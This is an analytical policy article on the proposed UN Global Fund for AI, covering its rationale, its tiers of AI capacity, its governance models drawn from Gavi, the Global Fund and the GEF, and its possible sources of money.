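# The debate over the proposed UN Global Fund for AI

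## What the fund would do and how the proposal developed

The Global Fund for AI is a proposed international fund that would pay for basic artificial intelligence capacity in the countries that have the least of it. The money would go to training, data, computing power and the means to adapt existing AI models. Its main advocate is UN Secretary-General António Guterres, who wants donors to give $3 billion voluntarily. He has used several names for it, including the Global Fund on AI and the Global Fund for AI Capacity Development. The short form "the AI fund" avoids confusion with the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, a health fund that has made grants since 2002 and is usually called "the Global Fund".

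AI is very unevenly distributed. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and all other countries had 10%. These figures come from the *Preliminary Report* (2026) of the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, the first product of a group of 40 experts that the UN set up to assess the evidence on AI. The countries the fund is meant for are far from competing over such clusters. In 2024, 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

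### Why private investors stay away

Guterres made the case for a fund in the UN's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), a report to the General Assembly (A/79/966). He argued that in countries with little AI capacity, risk-adjusted returns (what investors expect to earn after allowing for the chance of losing their money) are often too low to attract enough private capital. A computing centre with unreliable power and internet, for example, will have high costs, and few local firms will be able to buy what it sells.

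Taken alone, this shows only that AI is a poor investment there, which is not enough to justify a subsidy. The argument for public money also requires that the country as a whole gain more than an investor could collect. Many of the benefits Guterres expects from the spending are of this kind. Nobody can charge for a legislature that understands what it is regulating. If a company pays to record speech in a small language or to train engineers, much of the benefit will go to rivals and foreign employers. The investments also depend on each other. Computers are of little use without people to run them, and trained people tend to emigrate if they have nothing to work on at home, so no single investor has much reason to go first.

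It is much less certain how much the country would gain. The Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence found that AI in health care has produced measurable benefits where clinics, referrals and follow-up care were already in place. In India, AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people for diabetic retinopathy, which can cause blindness, but there was a care network to treat the patients it identified. A country without such a network might get very little from the same software. A sceptic could fairly conclude that the money should go first to electricity, internet connections and clinics, especially since, as Guterres himself points out, a third of humanity is still offline.

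He answers, in effect, that the first step is cheap. A country can start with a small amount of local computing, rent the rest from cloud providers, and pay for both out of taxes, aid or philanthropy. This seems to justify some parts of the package better than others. An official who can judge what a software vendor is offering is useful even where adoption is slow, but a pilot project is of little use in a hospital that cannot follow up on its results.

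### The five tiers and minimum AI capacity

To decide who needs grants and who can raise money elsewhere, the United Nations report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity.

| Tier | Label | Typical position | Finance likely to suit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | AI nascent | Usually no national AI strategy; unstable power and connections; few experts; little organised data | Domestic revenue, philanthropy, aid |
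| 1 | AI experimenters | Often a strategy; basic computing in universities or government bodies; first pilots in health, education and farming | Domestic revenue, philanthropy, aid |
| 2 | AI ready | National data centres or mid-sized computing clusters; start-ups appearing; a strategy in progress | Mixes of philanthropy, development bank loans and public-private partnerships |
| 3 | AI-enabled | AI in wide use across the economy; stable power; strong universities | The same mixes |
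| 4 | AI developers | Able to train large general-purpose models; leaders in research | Private shares and debt |

The report does not assign countries to tiers, but Guterres expects tiers 0 and 1 to consist mostly of least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. Together, these groups include 92 UN members.

The main difference between tier 0 and tier 1 is "minimum irreducible AI capacity", or minimum AI capacity for short. This means a minimum level of skills, computing power, data and models, together with a national AI strategy and international collaboration. Guterres expects it to be roughly similar in size everywhere, at least at first.

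For a tier 0 country, the computing part would consist of some local machines and data storage, open to both public bodies and private firms, plus cloud services. Local developers would fine-tune existing models, often ones that anyone can download, by training them a little further on local data. The country would not train large models of its own. The Panel sees an advantage in downloadable models because sensitive data can stay in the country and the producer cannot withdraw access. However, users can also remove these models' safeguards against misuse, and the producer cannot detect this.

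Data would be a large job because records on farming, health or schooling are often scattered and out of date, and models cover few of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The Panel estimates that over 1,000 languages already have the digital foundations for inclusion. On skills, the report distinguishes between people who build models, people who adapt them and people who use them at work. It suggests coding boot camps at local universities, incentives for graduates to stay, and ways to bring in experts who have moved abroad. A national AI centre would look after the shared equipment, work out what each sector needs and lead the training.

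The UN has begun helping governments develop AI strategies, part of the fund's proposed work, without waiting for a fund. In September 2026 it launched a guided online platform that takes a government from a first mandate to an adopted and costed AI strategy. Lesotho is the first country to use it, according to the programme for the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies' *UN Digital Cooperation Day 2026*. Lesotho first asked how it could get any computing power, given its limits on energy and water. A strategy can describe that problem and estimate the cost of solving it, but it doesn't provide the money.

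With the minimum in place, a country could try out AI in public services, write laws with some first-hand knowledge, build its own data sets and give its graduates a reason to stay. It could also take a real part in international talks on AI rules. The High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024) found that 118 countries were party to none of the seven international AI initiatives outside the UN that it compared. Safety testing has since become a more prominent reason for the fund. AI models perform worse, and can be less safe, in many languages from Africa and the Caribbean. In November 2026 the Panel published a brief on the value of countries running tests in their own languages.

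### How much money, and for how long

The United Nations report proposes an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion, which would move a group of countries from tier 0 to tier 1 over two to four years and help some progress towards tier 2. The AI fund would pool many donors' money under shared rules, and a steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would guide it. It would pay out quickly against clear benchmarks, have a limited life, and follow an exit strategy once it had met its goals.

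The report gives no cost per country, which makes the total hard to judge. If all 92 vulnerable states took part, $1 billion to $3 billion would give each about $11 million to $33 million. In a first group of 30, each would get roughly $33 million to $100 million. This could probably cover training, a strategy, data work and a good deal of rented computing, but it would not repair a national electricity grid, and unstable power is part of what defines tier 0.

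The time limit is harder to defend. In his own report, Guterres describes skills as something countries must keep updating, with ongoing investment, and countries will still have cloud bills after four years. He also describes access to private funding and loans as extremely challenging in both tier 0 and tier 1, so a country that graduates from one to the other leaves the fund before reaching the stage at which investors will pay. Guterres instead expects graduates to become better candidates for development finance from lenders such as the World Bank. The plan therefore depends on those lenders being ready to take over on time, and the report contains no commitment from any of them.

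### From recommendation to $3 billion call

The idea came from the High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts that the UN formed in October 2023 and who served in a personal capacity. In its final report, in September 2024, the body recommended a global fund as one of seven new arrangements, which also included a scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue. According to the news outlet GZERO Media, the fund would collect public and private donations and concentrate on countries with fewer resources. Its purpose was to "put a floor under the AI divide", a phrase UN documents have repeated ever since.

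The Advisory Body said it wanted a new fund because it could find no global fund with the size and mandate for the job. It said existing UN funds, such as the Joint Sustainable Development Goals Fund, had trouble raising private money, had little expertise in AI, and did not always give money to recipients other than UN agencies, including national governments. In remarks the UN published, Guterres fully supported all of the recommendations.

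Governments were more guarded in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that they adopted that same month as an annex to General Assembly resolution 79/1. In a passage that appears in the United Nations' *Objective 5.9*, a page that tracks progress on the Compact, they asked the Secretary-General to develop "innovative voluntary financing options" for AI capacity-building. The options were to "take into account" the Advisory Body's recommendations on a fund and to complement the UN's existing funding mechanisms. The request did not create a fund or commit any government to one.

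Guterres set out the options in July 2025 in report A/79/966. The main one was the AI fund, alongside a forum where funders would coordinate and a scheme for matching gifts of goods and services to countries' needs. He argued that even if a $60 billion fund announced for Africa reached all 54 countries there, 48 vulnerable states in other regions might still get nothing. That September, in a speech launching the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to every country, he promised that he would "soon" consult governments and potential funders on setting up the fund.

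Guterres made $3 billion a public target in February 2026, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, he called the sum less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, which is true of any company with revenue above $300 billion a year. The figure was the top of the range in his own earlier report, and he did not say whether it was still an initial commitment or was now the full amount.

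He also described the call as "encouraged by the General Assembly", without naming a text. He most likely meant the request in the Compact, since no other Assembly text on the fund is known. If so, "encouraged" somewhat overstates the Assembly's position. It had stressed the need for more investment, especially from companies and philanthropy, and asked for options that took the idea of a fund into account, but it had not asked anyone to start raising money.

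The Scientific Panel's report of July 2026 offers the AI fund only limited support. The Panel devotes one sentence to it, saying that financing from many kinds of contributor, including this fund, "may help". A stronger endorsement would have been unusual, because the Panel's mandate is to inform policy without prescribing it. The sentence follows a remark that developing AI has become so large an effort that coalitions of countries may have to pool their money, data, energy and talent. Developing AI on that scale is a much bigger undertaking than taking a country from tier 0 to tier 1, and the Panel does not say whether $3 billion would be enough for either.

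Later that month, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, Guterres announced that he would soon present recommendations for the fund, as Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026) reported. He described more progress on a related project, a UN-supported network of centres for building AI capacity, for which more than 20 countries had already nominated centres. Nominating a centre is a much smaller commitment for a government than paying into a pooled fund.

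### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

Searches of UN pages and news coverage up to early December 2026 found no published recommendations and no pledge of money from any government, foundation or company. Private promises may exist, but donors who want credit for a gift usually announce it, and ten months have passed since New Delhi.

The most recent official account dates from 23 November, when the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), a story by the UN's news service that allAfrica republished, still described the fund as something Guterres "has proposed". The summit ended with an appeal to governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants suggested shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most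 AI computing, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The AI fund could buy such pools, or donors could support them without the fund.

Guterres leaves office at the end of December, after ten years. In *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) argue that the choice of his successor is critical for the UN's work on AI. The AI fund is vulnerable because so much of it rests on his personal initiative. The Compact called for a report from the Secretary-General on financing options, which he submitted, and the UN's tracking page marks that task as completed. The consultations, the $3 billion target and the promised recommendations all went beyond what the Compact required, so a successor could drop them without violating it. The Assembly could change that by explicitly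 requesting a fund. Otherwise, even if Guterres publishes his recommendations in his last weeks, someone else will have to decide whether to raise the money.

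## Who would control the grants: lessons from Gavi, the Global Fund and the GEF

Before donors pay into the AI fund, they will want to know who decides how the money is spent, and so will the countries hoping to receive it. In the 2025 United Nations report, Guterres outlined how grants would work. A country would submit a proposal with goals, activities and a budget. Independent technical panels would assess it, and a steering committee would guide the decision. The country might receive the money in stages as it met agreed targets, with independent evaluators monitoring the work.

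Gavi, the Global Fund and the Global Environment Facility (GEF) have long experience with steps like these. Gavi, an alliance of governments, foundations, agencies and companies, has paid for vaccines in poorer countries since 2000. The GEF has financed environmental projects in developing countries since 1991. Each of the three funds has had to settle who proposes, who reviews and who votes. Guterres has left much of this open for the AI fund, especially the voting.

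### The country's proposal

Guterres would start a grant the way the Global Fund does, where a national committee called a country coordinating mechanism brings government, civil society and community groups together to plan and monitor programmes. An AI version would work with the authorities to write the national plan for AI capacity. Such a committee makes it harder for one ministry to order whatever it wants, such as a showpiece data centre.

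The seats may be hard to fill. Patients and clinics have an obvious stake in AIDS treatment, but it is less clear who would speak for the people a national AI plan affects. Tier 0 countries also have few AI experts, and those qualified to write the plan may work for the university or telecoms company that would receive the money. Even in health, the results were uneven. *Financing the AI Triad* (Velasco, Adan and colleagues, 2026), the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's comparison of nine international funds, judged that the Global Fund's committees gave local people more power, but that projects suited local conditions better in some countries than in others.

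A fund also needs rules on who can hold its grants. GEF money reaches projects through approved agencies, such as the World Bank and the UN Development Programme. The GEF now has 18 of these agencies, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–6 June 2025* (2025). It is considering up to three more, mainly to improve access for small island states and the least developed countries. The AI fund is meant for these same countries, which evidently still have trouble getting GEF money after 35 years. Guterres does not say whether a government could hold an AI grant itself. If only UN agencies could, the AI fund would repeat a fault that the High-level Advisory Body found in existing UN funds.

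Gavi has been giving recipients more control. Countries can now choose some of the vaccines it pays for according to their own priorities, as Health Policy Watch's *Gavi Cuts Staff and Support to WHO and UNICEF* reported, and Gavi has promised them less paperwork. It plans to cut its contracts from 700 to about 60, according to Devex's *Sania Nishtar*, an article about its chief executive. The AI fund could combine grants from the start, because a government with a handful of AI specialists could manage one grant for skills, data and computing much more easily than three.

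### Technical review

At Gavi, an Independent Review Committee must first approve each grant. The Global Fund has a Technical Review Panel of independent specialists in health, development and finance. The GEF's scientific panel only gives advice. Under the founding rules in the GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023), the chief executive endorses each project before final approval. Any four members of the governing Council can call in a project for review, but only if they believe it breaks the GEF's rules or policies.

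Guterres writes that the AI fund's investment decisions would be "subject to" independent panels. This could mean that a panel can block a grant, or only that the steering committee must read the panel's opinion before making its own decision. A binding review would protect better against political favours, but it would also make it more important to find independent reviewers. Many of the people who know what a computing cluster should cost work for companies that sell or rent them.

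### Who votes

The United Nations report does not specify how many seats the steering committee of donors, UN bodies and recipients' representatives would have, or how it would vote. Smaller donors and civil society would give their views through a separate advisory group. When Guterres discusses the Global Fund as a model, he recommends a board with "balanced representation". A committee on which large donors and UN bodies held most of the seats would match his description of the steering committee but would not meet that recommendation.

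If UN agencies held seats on the committee, they could be voting on grants that paid for their own work. Several already run AI training and help governments with AI strategies, and Guterres says their programmes would benefit from more money. At the GEF, the agencies that carry out projects attend Council meetings but have no vote.

Gavi spreads its seats more widely. By its own description, its board has 28 members, made up of 18 representatives of institutions, nine independents and the chief executive. Velasco and colleagues give the same total but describe eight voting blocs, one of which consists of only two independents. The chief executive has no vote, so the nine independents hold a third of the votes and could settle a dispute between donors and recipients.

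Donor governments have only five of Gavi's board seats, which they divide among themselves according to how much each has pledged for the current period. The United States lost its seat because it had not pledged, Devex's *Scoop* reported in January 2026. Even so, Velasco and colleagues judge that the balance of power at Gavi tilts towards donors. Donors probably have more influence than their number of seats suggests, because a donor that loses a vote can give less next time.

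The GEF protects donors and recipients more formally. In 1994, after developing countries called for more democratic decisions, it dropped the World Bank's system, in which votes follow each country's share of the bank's capital. Its Council now has 16 members from developing countries, 14 from developed countries and two from eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Under *Rules of Procedure for the GEF Council* (GEF, 2024), the Council normally decides by consensus, and a member can demand a formal vote only when consensus fails. The motion then needs the support of 60% of participating countries, and those countries must have given at least 60% of all contributions. Velasco and colleagues are therefore wrong to write that the Council needs a double majority "for any decision".

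Suppose the AI fund adopted this rule and, to use invented numbers, had 50 member countries. Ten of them are donors and have given $3 billion in total, with $1.3 billion from Country A and $1.7 billion from the other nine. To pass, a motion needs the support of at least 30 countries that have together given at least $1.8 billion.

| Who votes yes | Share of countries | Share of contributions | Result |
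|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 recipients | 80% | 0% | Fails |
| All 10 donors and 19 recipients | 58% | 100% | Fails |
| Everyone except A | 98% | 57% | Fails |
| A, two donors that gave $500 million between them, and 27 recipients | 60% | 60% | Passes |

Country A can block any motion alone because it gave more than 40% of the money. Any 21 countries can also block a motion together, even if none of them has paid anything. Being absent has the same effect as voting no, because the percentages are based on all members and all contributions.

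Contributions to the GEF also count cumulatively. If A stopped giving but remained a member, it would keep its veto until the other donors had added $250 million. At Gavi, a donor that stops pledging can lose its seat within months. The GEF's method rewards past generosity and gives donors a reason to pay early, but it could leave the AI fund under the control of a government that had lost interest in it.

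Velasco and colleagues propose that no contributor hold more than 20% of the votes. A contributor of $1.3 billion would then need allies to block a decision, though it might also see less reason to give that much. The AI fund would have to adapt the GEF's voting rule in any case, because only states can join the GEF and Guterres hopes to raise money from foundations and companies too. Someone would have to decide whether their gifts should count towards a vote.

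### Payment and evaluation

The Global Fund uses performance-based funding, paying each grant in stages as the recipient meets agreed targets and spends the money properly. It has paid out more than $65 billion in over 100 countries since 2002. Guterres suggests the same method for the AI fund, with payments tied to milestones in AI capacity. He also recommends ordinary grants for tier 0 countries, to give them stability and let them plan.

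The two methods conflict. If a country misses its target because the power failed for three months, a strict fund will withhold the next payment, and the country will fall further behind. A fund that excuses every missed target is in effect making ordinary grants, but with more paperwork. One compromise would be to guarantee a basic payment for salaries and running costs and make only the rest depend on results.

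Guterres's plans for evaluation are ambitious. He wants a public report each year on how AI capability and use have changed and how this has affected development, as well as open data and independent evaluation while projects are still running. His plans for financial reporting are weaker. The United Nations report proposes making contributions and decisions public, but reporting spending only "in the aggregate". A journalist in a recipient country could learn that the committee had approved a grant, but not what the money bought. Guterres praises the Global Fund for its monitoring on the ground and its independent Inspector General, yet neither is among the features he lists for the AI fund to adapt. Adding them would cost little compared with a scandal in the fund's first years.

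### What the Oxford comparison adds

Velasco and colleagues looked at Gavi, the Global Fund, the GEF, the Green Climate Fund, the Adaptation Fund, the UN Technology Bank, the Global Infrastructure Facility, the Global Financing Facility and a scheme to support South Africa's move away from coal. They chose cases that differ in sector and mandate but share the problem of financing public goods in poorer countries. They reasoned that if a feature is associated with success in such different cases, it may also work for AI.

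They arrived at five principles:

- **Governance:** several groups share authority, and independent reviewers check proposals.
- **Local ownership:** each country prepares an investment plan that its government has endorsed.
- **Predictable finance:** donors commit for three to five years at a time, and the fund keeps a reserve that covers 12 months of payments.
- **Outcomes:** the fund tracks a small number of indicators and revises them as it learns.
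- **Integrity:** the fund reports its finances in real time, runs random audits and protects whistleblowers.

This is sensible advice, but the comparison is weak evidence for it. The study has no common measure of success. It credits Gavi's board structure with raising money, the Adaptation Fund's with approving 183 projects, and the GEF's double majority with preventing domination. Many things besides governance could explain the money raised and the projects approved, and the ratings in the study's annexes cast doubt on the claim that the double majority prevented domination.

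| | Gavi | Global Fund | GEF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance of power | Tilted by donor influence | Donors dominate | Donors influence strategy |
| Ability to adapt | Slow to meet new challenges | Adjusts plans using feedback | Slow |
| Fit with local needs | Follows national vaccination plans | Varies by country | Mixed |
| Indicators | Well defined | Tailored to each country | Count outputs; relevance varies |

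On these ratings, donors have too much influence at all three funds, despite very different rules. The annexes conflict in places, with one describing Gavi as slow to adapt and another as adjusting in real time. Some of the totals are also questionable. The study gives the amount Gavi has raised as $23 billion in one place and $21 billion in another, and its figure of $55.4 billion for the Global Fund is well below the UN's.

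Velasco and colleagues also warn that a narrow donor base makes a fund's priorities unstable. They report that 50 donors provided 92% of the resources in the Global Fund's seventh fundraising round, and that this allowed donors to attach conditions that recipients did not always want. The warning is plausible, but the figure is weak evidence for it, because 50 donors giving equal amounts would each have provided less than 2%. The share given by the largest two or three donors would be much more informative. Their main example is Liberia, where they say indicators chosen by donors displaced local health targets, but they cite no source for this.

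The paper calls direct application to AI "untested" and describes its framework as a preliminary design that rests on analogy. Its authors found no published research on which ways of financing AI capacity succeed in low-income countries.

Gavi and the Global Fund are also re-examining their own governance. In a committee report, Gavi (2026) described plans for an outside evaluation of whether its governance still suits current conditions. According to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55th Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026), the Global Fund board's July 2026 agenda included its own effectiveness and closer collaboration with Gavi. Anyone designing the AI fund should consider what these organisations now want to change as well as their existing rules.

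### Can a fund measure AI capacity?

Vaccinations are fairly easy to count because clinics record each dose and surveys can check the records. Deaths are harder to count, but health agencies have estimated them for decades. Velasco and colleagues report that AIDS-related deaths in countries the Global Fund supports fell by 73% between 2002 and 2023. National budgets and other donors also paid for treatment, so the Global Fund can't take all the credit, but there is no dispute about which outcome improved.

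There is no agreed way to measure AI capacity. The AI fund's main benchmark would be a country's move from tier 0 to tier 1, but Guterres defines the tiers with phrases such as "basic compute infrastructure" and "a small but growing pool" of professionals. Two honest assessors could easily disagree about whether a country had reached tier 1. A government could also meet his most concrete milestones without improving any public services. These milestones, which appear in a footnote on debt relief, are setting up a minimum of computing power, training a certain number of people and writing a national strategy.

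In November 2026 the Scientific Panel made a similar point about such figures. Counts of computing power, models and trained people "tell only part of the story", according to the UN Innovation Network's summary, *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*. Expertise, relevant data, working institutions and the ability to evaluate AI matter too. Countries can use existing systems, adapt open models or build their own, as Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reported from the same brief. Under a target for local computing power, a country that sensibly rented all its computing would appear to have failed.

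The GEF may be a better guide here than the Global Fund. Environmental benefit has no single unit either, so the GEF counts things like hectares and tonnes. Velasco and colleagues credit it with supporting 130 million hectares of protected areas between the 2022 and 2024 fiscal years, but that figure is weak evidence of whether the wildlife there recovered. Of the older funds, the GEF has the measurement problem most like the AI fund's, and its indicators have the weakest rating.

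The goods are also different. The same vaccine works in many countries, and Gavi can keep buying it for years. But chips lose value as faster ones appear, and a grant agreement that names a particular AI model may be out of date before the first payment.

Supporters of the health funds' methods can reply that staged grants and revised targets are designed for this kind of uncertainty. Velasco and colleagues propose a first payment that covers 12 months, while the country starts work and records its starting point. The second payment is released after a review in which activities and targets are adjusted. Gavi revises its measures in each funding cycle. In July 2026 its board also approved $250 million for unforeseeable emergencies, as allAfrica's *Gavi Doubles Down On Global Immunization Drive* reported, so a large fund can leave some money uncommitted.

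This reply deals fairly well with ageing technology, because a country can rent computing power a year at a time and switch to a better model when one appears. Some of the spending also keeps its value. The Panel considers data the layer with the most potential for reuse and the one where investment is scarcest. The main exception is hardware that a country buys outright, which is a reason to buy little of it early on.

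Revising a target helps when the number turns out to be too high or too low, but not when nobody knows what to count. Allowing revisions also carries a risk, because a government that is about to miss its target and a fund that wants to report success would both gain from switching to an easier one.

Independent reviewers could refuse the switch, but reviews take time. In December 2025 a committee at Gavi asked the board to waive independent review for some changes to grants that reviewers had already approved, so that countries could move to a new grant system in 2026. The request may have been reasonable, but an AI fund would need to change its grants more often and would face the same pressure to waive review each time. It would also have little time to learn, because a two-year grant reviewed every 12 months contains only one payment that depends on results.

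A better approach would fix a grant's purpose at the start and let the means change. The Panel suggests test sets, written with help from native speakers, to show how well AI works in a country's own languages. These would give a fund something definite to measure, but the score could rise simply because a foreign company had released a better model. It would be more useful to count how many patients reached treatment after an AI screening, or how many farmers acted on the advice they received. The AI fund could judge individual grants reasonably well by such figures. But the figures differ from project to project and cannot be added up, so the fund would find it much harder to show donors what their $3 billion had achieved as a whole.

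## Where the money would come from and what contributors might want

Contributions to the AI fund would be voluntary. In the United Nations report, Guterres expects governments and philanthropies to provide the core funding. He also lists less familiar sources: small contributions from technology companies and digital-asset exchanges, bonds, debt swaps, and loans from development banks. Several of these change only when a donor pays or which budget the money comes from. The outcome therefore depends mostly on how much governments and philanthropies will give and what companies would want in return for making up the difference.

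### Pledges from governments and philanthropies

The UN already has a small voluntary fund in this field, the Digital Cooperation Fund, which pays for work on AI governance, open-source software and digital public services. Its annual report, *An Open, Free and Secure Digital Future for All* (2026), lists $8.6 million in commitments up to March 2026. The donors are nine governments and three philanthropic organisations, and the largest commitment is $2 million. None of the donors is an AI company, and no new donor had joined since October 2024.

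The UN Technology Bank, which builds scientific and technical capacity in the least developed countries, does better. Velasco and colleagues put its voluntary income at about $40 million a year, but they think the bank relies too heavily on voluntary contributions. Guterres prefers to cite Unitaid, a global health agency that has received over $2.5 billion from a charge on airline tickets since 2006.

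| Fund | Money raised | Time to raise $3 billion at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Cooperation Fund | $8.6 million, November 2023 to March 2026 | About 800 years |
| UN Technology Bank | About $40 million a year | 75 years |
| Unitaid's airline ticket charge | Over $2.5 billion, 2006 to 2025 | About 23 years |
| The Global Fund | $11.4 billion for three years | Under 10 months |

Voluntary pledges can easily reach $3 billion if large governments treat the cause as a priority. But even the health funds are now falling short. *Global Fund Raises Record $11.4 Billion, Including $4.6B from United States* (fundsforNGOs, 2026) gives the total for the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria as $11.4 billion. The target was $18 billion, and the total was not a record, since the previous round raised over $15 billion. Some large donors, including France and Japan, had yet to announce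 their pledges. The United States cut its pledge from $6 billion to $4.6 billion but still accounted for 40% of the total.

Gavi's donors pledged a little over $9 billion in June 2025, against a target of $11.9 billion, and the United States was not among them. The GEF's ninth replenishment was still open in spring 2026, when GreenTech Lead reported that more pledges were expected. The OECD, which tracks aid from rich countries, reported that it fell about 7% in 2024, to $212 billion, and forecast a steeper fall for 2025. With aid falling, a government that gave to the AI fund might well take the money from health. The shortfall at the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria alone, $6.6 billion, is more than twice what Guterres wants for AI.

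Supporters of the AI fund can reasonably reply that they are asking for a small sum for a limited time. Spread over three years, $3 billion would be $1 billion a year, or about half of one per cent of the 2024 aid total. Twenty governments could cover that by giving $50 million a year each.

The AI fund could also attract donors who have never paid for vaccines. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, has said it will commit 5% of its shares to a public benefit fund. AFP's *From Carnegie to Claude* (2026) put the stake's possible value at around $70 billion, so less than a twentieth of it would pay for the whole AI fund. But the shares could lose value, and nobody has announced that any of this money will go to the UN.

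So far, contributors have mostly kept control of their money for AI. Velasco and colleagues list commitments by Microsoft of $1.7 billion in Indonesia, $1.3 billion in Mexico and $300 million in South Africa. Together these exceed the AI fund's target. None of the three countries is among the 92 that the UN classes as vulnerable. Google's commitment for the whole of Africa was $37 million.

Governments behave similarly. Canada has raised its computing fund to C$1 billion and will pay more when firms use computing owned and run in Canada, according to Stan's *Canada adds C$700M to its AI compute fund, favouring home-grown clouds* (2026). Canada's fund is roughly twenty times the $33 million each vulnerable country would get if the proposed UN fund raised $3 billion and split it evenly. The United States, which opposes global governance of AI, has joined Australia, India and Japan in backing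 a scheme to widen access to AI in the Indo-Pacific. The scheme is part of a broader aid plan of more than $85 million, according to EconoTimes' *Quad Leaders Back AI Accelerator* (2026).

This suggests that $3 billion is affordable. But the donors who could pay it seem to like choosing the country, the project and often the supplier, and they would have to give up those choices in a pooled fund.

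### A few cents on each transaction

Guterres's most original idea is for a group of large technology platforms to donate between 0.01% and 0.05% of the value of "relevant technology transactions", or one to five cents on a $100 purchase. He expects customers and shareholders to barely notice.

To raise $3 billion, the platforms would have to handle $6 trillion of transactions at a rate of 0.05%, or $30 trillion at 0.01%. A company with $300 billion of transactions a year would give $150 million a year at the higher rate, so seven companies of that size would reach the target in about three years. At the lower rate, it would take thirty-five such companies to raise the same amount in the same time.

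Shareholders might notice the contribution if the company keeps only a small share of each transaction. A payment service that earns 1% of the money it processes would give away 5% of its revenue at the top rate. Guterres does not say which transactions are relevant, and every member would have a reason to prefer a narrow definition.

He offers two precedents, Unitaid's ticket charge and the universal service funds that many countries use to extend telephone and internet coverage. Both rely on compulsory payments, whereas a technology company could stay out of the group or leave it after a bad year. Because an airline can't opt out of a ticket charge, it knows that its competitors are paying too. Although it is compulsory, Unitaid's charge has raised only about $130 million a year.

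The proposal for digital assets is even less detailed. Cryptocurrency exchanges and other blockchain services would donate a small part of each transaction, but Guterres does not give a rate or estimate how much this would raise. He approaches them because blockchains, like AI, use a lot of computing.

Income of this kind also rises and falls with the market. The Adaptation Fund, which helps poorer countries adapt to climate change, once relied on an automatic 2% share of the carbon credits issued under a UN scheme. That income fell when the carbon market declined, and Velasco and colleagues describe how the fund came to depend on voluntary pledges. A tier 0 country's cloud bill would stay the same even if cryptocurrency trading slowed down. Money from transactions could reasonably pay for extras, but a fund that relied on it to pay salaries would be taking a big risk.

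### Bonds, debt swaps and loans

The model for AI development bonds is Gavi's International Finance Facility for Immunisation. Governments sign legally binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years. The World Bank, as treasury manager, sells investors bonds backed by those pledges. Gavi gets the proceeds immediately, and the governments' payments later repay the bondholders. According to Guterres, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

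The bonds make donors' future payments available now, and donors pay interest in return. If the AI fund wanted $3 billion now and investors accepted 4% a year (an invented but plausible rate), donors would have to pay about $221 million a year for 20 years, or $4.4 billion in total, before fees. This may still suit a government that can't find the money in this year's budget, and a binding pledge also remains in force after a change of government.

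The interest on vaccine bonds is easy to justify because a child vaccinated this year benefits for decades. Guterres suggests using bonds for data centres, with an even longer repayment period than Gavi's. The building and its power supply might last that long, but the chips won't, and donors would still be paying for them long after they had become useless. Bonds also fit badly with a fund that is supposed to finish its work in two to four years. If donors wanted to use them, data and training would be better purchases, since a good collection of recorded speech remains useful when the hardware changes.

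In a debt swap, a creditor cancels part of what a country owes, and the country spends an equivalent amount on AI. This often wouldn't give the "immediate fiscal relief" that Guterres says it would. Suppose a country owes $50 million, payable at $5 million a year for ten years, and the creditor cancels the debt on condition that the country invests $50 million in AI within four years. The country would then have to find an average of $12.5 million a year instead of $5 million. It would end up with computers and trained staff instead of just a paid-off loan, which may be a good bargain, but its budget would be tighter during those four years.

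A debt swap helps a country more if the creditor requires it to spend less than the debt being cancelled, or lets it spread that spending over the old repayment schedule. If the debt was in local currency, the country might now need dollars to buy chips and cloud services. A country that was never going to repay takes on a new obligation and gets no relief from the cancellation. Debt swaps could go ahead without the AI fund, since none of this money would have to pass through it.

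Co-financing would combine the AI fund's grants with loans from multilateral development banks, which are owned by many governments. According to GreenTech Lead, the GEF has provided more than $27 billion in grants alongside $155 billion in co-financing, or nearly $6 for each dollar of its own. At that ratio, $500 million in grants would come with almost $3 billion in co-financing. But we can't tell from the ratio how much of the co-financing banks and governments would have spent anyway.

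Loans also have to be repaid, and Guterres thinks development finance becomes more viable as countries move up the tiers. Still, poor countries do borrow for digital infrastructure. Velasco and colleagues report that Rwanda has used cheap loans, including through a World Bank project, to build data centres and shared digital systems. They recommend planning computing together with power supply. The best use of the development banks seems to be lending for electricity and buildings, which are too expensive for the AI fund. The fund's grants would then cover training and data, which bring in little revenue to repay a loan.

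### What companies would get in return

All of these instruments still need contributors, and AI companies have the most money to give. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta had capital spending of $496.7 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker*, a rate of $3 billion in less than two days.

In one of Guterres's proposals, companies would offer their services at a discount or without profit and in return gain "access to emerging markets and talent pools". A matching service would pair their computing credits and training programmes with countries that had asked for help. He presents the whole effort as an investment in shared prosperity rather than charity.

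The offer of talent could work against the rest of his plan, which includes incentives for graduates to stay in the country. A company could meet its side of the deal by training fifty engineers and hiring the best ten to work abroad.

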